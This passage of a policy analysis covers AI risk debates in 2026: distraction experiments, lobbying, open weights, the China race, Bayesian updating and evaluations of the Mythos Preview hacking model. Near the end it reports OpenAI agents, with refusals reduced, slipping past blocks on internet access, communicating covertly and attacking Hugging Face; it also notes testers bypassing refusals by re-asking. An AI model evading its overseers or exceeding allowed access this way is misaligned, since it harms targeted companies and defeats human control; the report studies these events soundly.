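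| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the effects were real, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

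One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, though the adjusted result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third, larger study didn't reproduce this result. Its unadjusted figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second study is unlikely. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

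These experiments are good evidence against the claim about individual concern, but they provide much less evidence about institutions. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislative committee with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, so they can't show the effects of years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain unresolved.

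Concern doesn't always lead to action. In a preprint from campaign groups, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The groups have an interest in how campaigners spend their money. But their finding, if correct, would trouble both camps, because campaigners who lead with extinction may waste a chance to organise people without making anyone less worried about present harms.

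### Hype, investment and who gets heard

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' claims about institutions as premises and tested each one. They asked whether the supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They attribute both the rise and people's growing worry to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was probably the main cause of the rise, but dramatic warnings could have made a smaller contribution, and Swoboda and colleagues offer no data that could separate the two. Lennard offers better evidence against the claim that warnings attract investment, noting that AI shares fell during the September warnings. A few days of share prices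 can't settle the matter, but investors at least didn't bid up AI shares in response to talk of extinction. In August, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei had to deny that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the warnings give executives control of AI policy. They argue that executives already had money and influence, and that many academics and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But signing a statement isn't the same as having influence with ministers, and executives who already have influence can gain more by being the people who understand a frightening technology. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists listen to people inside the industry, whether enthusiastic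 or terrified, and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview gives her argument some support. Anthropic decided which organisations would hear about the danger early and get help with it, and Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* contrasts that coalition with the weak position of workers who raise alarms. Anthropic had a practical reason to start with the makers of widely used software, but that reason doesn't apply to decisions about how society should use such models.

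The next claim is that companies steer public discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues reply that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that OpenAI employees complained of agreements that stopped them from reporting safety concerns. Neither example is much use against this claim, because a company has to respond to a scandal about its current product whatever it prefers to discuss with legislators, and an employer can silence its staff while its chief executive talks about extinction.

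Replies to the claim that talk of catastrophe hides present harms are more convincing about what governments do. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The California example is weaker now, because the state passed a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, a year later. But SB 53 did not replace the deepfake laws, and the critics would need a case in which a law on catastrophic risk displaced one on present harms.

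Swoboda and colleagues' overall claim that attention to present harms has not fallen relies heavily on a single 2023 forum post about search trends and funding. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a government worried about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might think this useless. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to want budget figures, which the paper doesn't provide, but it doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong.

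### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Critics use the term for two different fears about AI, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other.

Gebru fears that rules will be too weak. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives present faulty products as "superintelligent" and lobby to police themselves, so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. Another fear is that only giant companies will be able to afford strict rules. If an annual audit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, and a company with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes LeCun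 as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see.

The companies' lobbying partly supports both fears. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured an agency to license the most capable AI systems, which could have protected OpenAI from newcomers. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom later vetoed, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and work with developers voluntarily.

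OpenAI therefore supported strict rules in general but opposed a specific bill when California was about to adopt it. This fits Gebru's fear better than the fear that rules will crush small rivals, because a company that wanted expensive regulation to keep out competitors would have had good reason to support the bill.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that the benefits of the amended California bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, and endorsed SB 53. It also supports controls on chip exports, which hurt Chinese competitors. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed a public letter in favour of open models in July 2026 and Anthropic did not. Amodei insisted that his company had never called for banning such models. Those who fear that strict rules will protect incumbents therefore have a stronger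 case against Anthropic than against its rivals, although SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers, including Anthropic.

The fight over state AI laws has probably had the highest stakes. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) says that the industry tried to get Congress to block these laws in 2025 and lost in the Senate 99 to 1, and that Congress then dropped a similar measure from a defence bill. The AI Now Institute and other groups signed Demand Progress' *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025). Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that more than 130 groups opposed another version, which two members of Congress proposed in June 2026. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) says that "Big Tech is celebrating" the proposal. These are opponents' accounts,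 and they tend to treat the industry as a single body, although Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws.

The campaign is strong evidence that large companies wanted to escape regulation, but weak evidence that they used fear of extinction to do it. Supporters mostly argued that companies couldn't cope with a patchwork of state laws and that America had to beat China. Fear of catastrophe made their task harder because it gave states another reason to act.

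The slowdown proposals of September 2026 give the critics a stronger case. Amodei's plan requires leading companies to agree on limits to progress. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, because such agreements usually harm customers and newcomers. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, who doesn't think extinction is a credible risk, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that large companies were claiming the right to "dictate the pace". An agreement could be necessary for safety and still preserve the lead of the companies that signed it, so a government that permitted one would need to control its terms.

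### Rules that both camps want

Many people who distrust the companies now take the danger seriously as well. The digital rights group Fight for the Future has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war. Its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict regulation that makes companies answer for the harm they have already done and prevents future harm. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* tells its left-wing readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. It lists further break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, present harms of the kind that people worried about loss of control had predicted.

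The two camps agreed on some points from the start. In 2023, the Stochastic Parrots authors supported the pause letter's proposal to watermark synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make the decisions about AI. Both camps also want outside audits. Khlaaf would base them on established risk assessment methods from other engineering fields, while Amodei's proposed legislation includes them alongside evaluators inside the companies. Klonick's proposal for incident reports after the July attack would serve both camps, because a report could show which precautions OpenAI had skipped and how the agents had behaved.

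They would still disagree about what the reports should cover. California's threshold for catastrophe counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a hiring system that rejected thousands of qualified applicants because of their race would not meet it. Gebru and Bender would want an inspector to start with that system and ask who built it and who profited from it.

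## The case for open access and fast development

Some people who distrust the large AI companies want developers to publish their models, so that no company can decide who uses them. Like people who want the United States to build AI faster than China, they often oppose rules that would delay or restrict model releases, although the two groups' reasons sometimes conflict.

### Power in too few hands

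If AI becomes as important as its makers expect, the companies with the best models will be able to decide who uses them and on what terms. LeCun fears that they will also control the information people see. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case in a long essay in August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he considered the biggest risk from AI to be one entity having too much control. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* quotes him as calling it "inherently problematic" to think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. Meta also published Muse Glimmer, an open model that runs on a computer with a single graphics card. The timing was awkward. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling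 concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, puts more weight on defence. After OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needed broad access to AI (statement in Common Dreams). Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during the attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

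Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, they said, many independent teams can look for faults and fix them.

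People who hold this view see a powerful closed model as a sign of dangerous concentration of power, however carefully its developer behaves. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to protect themselves. The US government can also cut off access, as it did in June when it banned Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that this unpredictability was pushing customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which keep working regardless of US government decisions.

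Open weights let many more people use a model than could build the next one. Earlier in 2026 Meta refused to publish the weights of Muse Spark, citing safety, and people who had built on its open models could do nothing about it. To make openness more dependable, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests requiring companies to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, in exchange for an exemption from competition law that would let them cooperate on security.

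The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, so it gains from openness, much as Anthropic may gain from alarm about AI risk. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the original list.

### The race with China

Supporters of the race argument expect AI to decide which country is strongest, and they don't expect China to slow down if America does. If they are right, an American slowdown would leave the world just as exposed to dangerous AI and would also give China the lead.

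When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. He also suggested that winning would help address the risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI "czar" who had helped keep that June's executive order voluntary, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. In a post quoted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (The Straits Times), Sacks told companies frightened by their own models to slow down if they liked, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

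A company can slow down alone, but it may lose customers to rivals that don't, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. Sacks seems to accept this reasoning when the rivals are countries.

People who make the race argument treat a strong foreign model as proof that restraint is futile. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of front-end coding tests. On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the American lead was gone and warned that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories "just as China accelerates".

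K3 also shows where the two arguments conflict. Supporters of open access can welcome a cheap, powerful model that anyone may run, but some Trump administration officials wanted to put its makers on a trade blacklist. When an American company publishes the weights of its best model, China can use them the same day. The Manhattan Institute still favours regular American releases, hoping the rest of the world will build on American technology. So far, much of the world builds on Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

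### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 scored 79.2 per cent on a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American school students. *Open-weight models*, a collection of analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

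A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Many commentators repeated that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of R1's base model, not earlier research or failed experiments.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Sacks said it proved that Trump was right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held back American companies without regard to whether China would hold back its own. But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, before the uproar began, so R1 could only serve as a justification afterwards. LeCun instead wrote that R1 showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who saw it as China overtaking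 America were misreading it.

Warnings about risk had much less effect. Bengio said that a closer race was usually bad for safety. Researchers at Cisco tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it refused none of them. Amodei said that R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests for withholding information useful for biological weapons, though he didn't yet consider it dangerous. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, mostly to protect their data, but the bans don't affect weights that people have already downloaded. Amodei responded mainly with an essay arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, on grounds of competition as well as safety.

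On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to ask whether safety rules requested by a large company would benefit the public or the company. He invoked both the race with China and the fear of concentrated power.

The competition argument had an advantage because R1 had visibly narrowed the American lead, while those who worried about catastrophe had to argue from what a later open model might do. Even the competitive threat looks smaller in hindsight. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike K3 and GLM-5.3. That is probably too sweeping, but R1 was less useful than its reputation suggested.

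### How China responded

Chinese leaders treated R1 as a national success. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release, and in February he was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Chinese competitors changed course, including Baidu, which published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 although its chief executive had argued for closed models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford finding that by September 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones.

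Mythos Preview got a more mixed reception. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found grudging respect in the Chinese technology press and little doubt about Anthropic's claims. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought the model mattered because it would let unskilled people attempt serious attacks, and he considered early access for large companies sensible. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more worried. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the software in which Mythos found flaws, but Chinese security firms could not join Project Glasswing and would have to find the flaws themselves.

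Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, argued that laboratories behind the frontier would find it harder to catch up if leading companies stopped selling their best models. Those laboratories could no longer use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This is a good reply to the claim that restraint is futile, because an American company that withholds a model may slow its followers too. How much it would slow them is disputed. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, while China's Commerce Ministry replied that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

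Chinese officials were suspicious of Mythos as well. Anthropic had refused access to a representative of a Chinese think tank, according to a New York Times report cited in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. By August, Chinese officials thought such models could serve as offensive weapons and were preparing countermeasures in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. In September, the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who saw the American positions for and against a slowdown as two ways to contain China.

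China has rejected a slowdown but has not settled on unlimited openness. In July Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry meanwhile tied openness to compliance systems and the national standards body began drafting rules for open releases. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls it plausible that Beijing would reserve a Chinese equivalent of Mythos for ministries and trusted companies. If it did, supporters of open access would lose their main supplier of strong models, and supporters of the race argument could no longer assume that China never withholds a model.

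### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching a new open model to an earlier closed one that performs about as well, then comparing their release dates. Their estimates for 2026 range from about four to nine months.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

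Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which took 32 steps to attack, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and as well on the 32-step attack as one released almost seven months earlier. Some forecasters expect the gap between open and closed models to grow because Chinese developers have less access to rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

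| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, open and closed models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, open and closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 and American models | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open and closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
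| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Chinese and Western models, a projection | Up to 9 months |

How K3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after the model's release. In 41 exploit tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 had supposedly erased America's lead, but it was far behind in the ability that had caused the most alarm about Mythos. It did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

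All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test, so they exclude any that laboratories keep private. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon an open model will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or repair a safeguard that fails. Users can also remove the safeguards, which were already weak on recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

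The signatories of the July letter accept that developers can't control published weights, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Nvidia told Axios that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face supports Nvidia's point, since closed models carried it out. But OpenAI could stop its agents and change its safeguards afterwards, which nobody could have done if criminals had been running an open model on their own computers.

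Equal access also doesn't give attackers and defenders equal chances. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. An Epoch AI experiment from October 2026 supports his point. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source browser, the fix is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and fixed those flaws, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped them.

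Supporters of openness have a stronger reply when they argue that Chinese companies will publish their models whatever American ones do. If so, an American company adds little danger by publishing a model no stronger than the best Chinese one. This doesn't apply to a frontier model, since publishing it would give everyone abilities they might otherwise have waited months for. Meta seems to accept that some models need a check, because Zuckerberg has promised that its independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

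### What the winner would control

The race argument assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. OpenAI was one of the world's leading AI developers in July 2026 and still failed to control its agents. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely, and that building it with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". If he is right, it makes little difference which country builds it first.

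Trump says robots are "not going to be taking over the world". Others argue that a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful than one with a rival close behind. That is a good reason to want a lead, but a lead makes the world safer only if the leader at some point uses the extra time to work on safety. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concludes that fear of losing to China could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, because any Chinese strength, such as abundant electricity, can seem to threaten the American lead. Qian thinks electricity makes little difference to how long America could slow down without losing its lead, because it can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

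Amodei's version of the argument has a limit, because he thinks democracies can slow down by about the length of their lead. The 2026 estimates put that lead at four to nine months, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes to spend on alignment.

Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the victory would last. If Chinese companies keep matching American models within months, being first brings only a temporary advantage. That advantage could become permanent if AI systems improved themselves so quickly that nobody else could catch up, but in August 2025 Sacks dismissed predictions of such a rapid take-off. Even a temporary lead could decide a conflict, because a country that finds the flaws in its enemy's power grid six months early can attack before the enemy has fixed them.

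## What a release can show about catastrophic risk

People who wanted to halt AI development, people who wanted to speed it up and people who thought the danger was exaggerated all found support for their views in Claude Mythos Preview, though they can't all have read it correctly. How much a release should change someone's mind depends on what the model can do and what that person expected beforehand.

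### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the right size for a change of belief. It is easiest to apply to odds. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When news arrives, this person estimates how likely the news would be if a catastrophe were coming and how likely it would be if none were, then divides the first figure by the second. The answer is the likelihood ratio, and

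new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For illustration, take a person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent before a release, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the news of the release is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to about 5.9 per cent. If the person fully expected the release and the exact abilities the model turned out to have, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 and the probability stays at 5 per cent.

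A surprising release isn't by itself a reason to change an estimate of catastrophic risk. A model that wrote exceptionally good poetry, for example, would be about equally surprising whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

Bayes' rule limits how often a release should make anyone more worried. Suppose a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent thinks that the next release has a 60 per cent chance of looking alarming if a catastrophe is coming and a 30 per cent chance if not. The overall chance of an alarming release is then 31.5 per cent. An alarming release would raise the person's estimate to 9.5 per cent, and any other release would lower it to 2.9 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 5 per cent, the same as the original estimate. The two must match because a person who expected to be more worried on average after the release would have good reason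 to be more worried already.

People who become more alarmed at every release are misjudging their own expectations. If they multiply their odds of catastrophe by 1.2 each time, ten releases take them from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent, although they could have predicted every step. They should have started with a higher estimate or reacted less. People who become more reassured each time a release causes no disaster make the same mistake in the other direction.

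Frequent relief is still reasonable if each good release lowers a person's estimate of the risk only slightly and a rare bad one would raise it much more. For example, if someone's estimate is 5 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of it falling to 4.5 per cent balances a 5 per cent chance of it jumping to 14.5 per cent. Several alarms in a row can also be reasonable if each model beat expectations, but the person should then expect more from the next one.

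Two sides may accept the same evidence and still disagree as much as before. If the evidence is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, someone who put the risk at 5 per cent would move to 9.5 per cent, and someone who put it at 90 per cent would move to 94.7 per cent.

The ratio also depends on which catastrophe a person means. A much better hacking tool might double the odds of a devastating cyberattack but hardly change the odds of extinction. *Against Credulous AI Hype* recommends reading release documents as advertising, so outside tests, which could have gone against the company, are a better basis for estimating either risk.

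### The simulated company network

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, or range, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It later gave open-weight models the same test.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

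Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good, all three of the completed attacks in their 20 attempts would still have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten, by luck. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) adds that Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. Being the first to finish therefore made Mythos Preview look further ahead than it was, and its average lead of six steps is a fairer measure.

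The network was also easy to attack because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

That supports Marcus's general complaint about easy test conditions. It doesn't support the claim by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quoted in *How good is Mythos?*, that the model could "break into almost any computer on Earth". But it also counts against the view that Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, because a government body with nothing to sell had watched the model carry out a long attack by itself.

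In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company network range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which focuses on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed to complete the second range. Neither range had defenders. The model had improved considerably without a new release, so people who judge danger by release announcements may miss some important changes.

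GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, also completed the company network test in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Sceptics could fairly say GPT-5.5's result shows that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The result is also bad news for anyone who hoped that only one careful company would have such a model.

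### Small models and the corrected code

AISLE's experiment, in which eight smaller models all recognised a FreeBSD flaw when given the faulty code, became the sceptics' favourite evidence. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Stanislav Fort, also reports weaker results for small models. On a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, one cheap open-weight model worked out the whole problem and another worked out much of it. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

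After Fort published, a reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time. Only one consistently classified the corrected code as safe, and three never did. If a model reports a flaw whether or not there is one, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence of a flaw.

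Fort also asked the models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned well, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get past the main obstacle. Several suggested other methods, which AISLE did not test.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that cheap models can do much of the analysis once something else has found the right piece of code. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* lists Schneier, Marcus and Newport among those who cited the experiment, and says that public discussion often went far beyond what AISLE had claimed.

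AISLE has since produced better evidence for its position. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that the company ran its full system on FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it, and found three more flaws. AISLE sells that system, but others independently confirmed the flaws. Good search software built around ordinary models can evidently find flaws that Anthropic's scan missed.

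Results from real software are mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations disclosed many more serious flaws after Mythos Preview appeared. In April the number was 142 per cent above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so people were looking much harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them most clearly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

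### Ahead of which trend?

According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), Anthropic's chart of its own index of general ability shows a gain of about 8 points in the two months after Opus 4.6, which would previously have taken about six months. By Anthropic's steepest estimate, progress had become more than four times as fast.

Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with the company's earlier models. *How good is Mythos?* used public benchmark results to estimate the model's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers all developers, and put it one to two months ahead of the trend. Some of the apparent jump in Anthropic's chart was probably the company catching up with OpenAI. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March. The estimates for Mythos Preview are between about 160 and 162.

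Estimates of Mythos's hacking ability differ much more. In May, *How good is Mythos?* put it less than a month ahead of trend and level with GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The June estimate is more convincing because it draws on newer, harder tests. The May analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 81.8. Epoch AI suspects that models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, and a test that is too easy hides differences between strong models. Some earlier comparisons had also used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview. The large lead was measured on turning known flaws into working attacks, because there was no comparably hard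 public test of finding flaws.

Marcus was therefore roughly right that Mythos Preview was incrementally better in general, but wrong if he meant that it was incrementally better at writing attacks. The model was close to the fully expected release in the example, so someone who had extended Epoch AI's line into April should hardly have changed their view of AI progress as a whole, though they had good reason to worry more about cyberattacks.

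### The attack on Hugging Face

Until July 2026, most of the evidence about catastrophic risk came from tests that stayed within their limits. That month, an OpenAI hacking test led to an attack on Hugging Face, which detected and contained it. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both with their usual refusals reduced. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, METR counted 1,200 agents that should have been working separately. They shared more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

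The attack provides some evidence about misuse, even though no criminal took part. The agents broke into a real company that was able to respond, which AISI could not test on its ranges. Criminals with the same models and the same weakened refusals could presumably have broken in too, although the company did catch the agents.

The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence about loss of control. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, wrote that "the AI itself was the attacker" (quoted in Common Dreams). The events leading up to the attack are more worrying than the attack itself. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised access in May and blocked it, but agents kept finding other ways onto the internet through June. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff rebuilt the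 affected system without understanding that agents had been using it to communicate. Neither of OpenAI's two interventions before the attack solved the problem.

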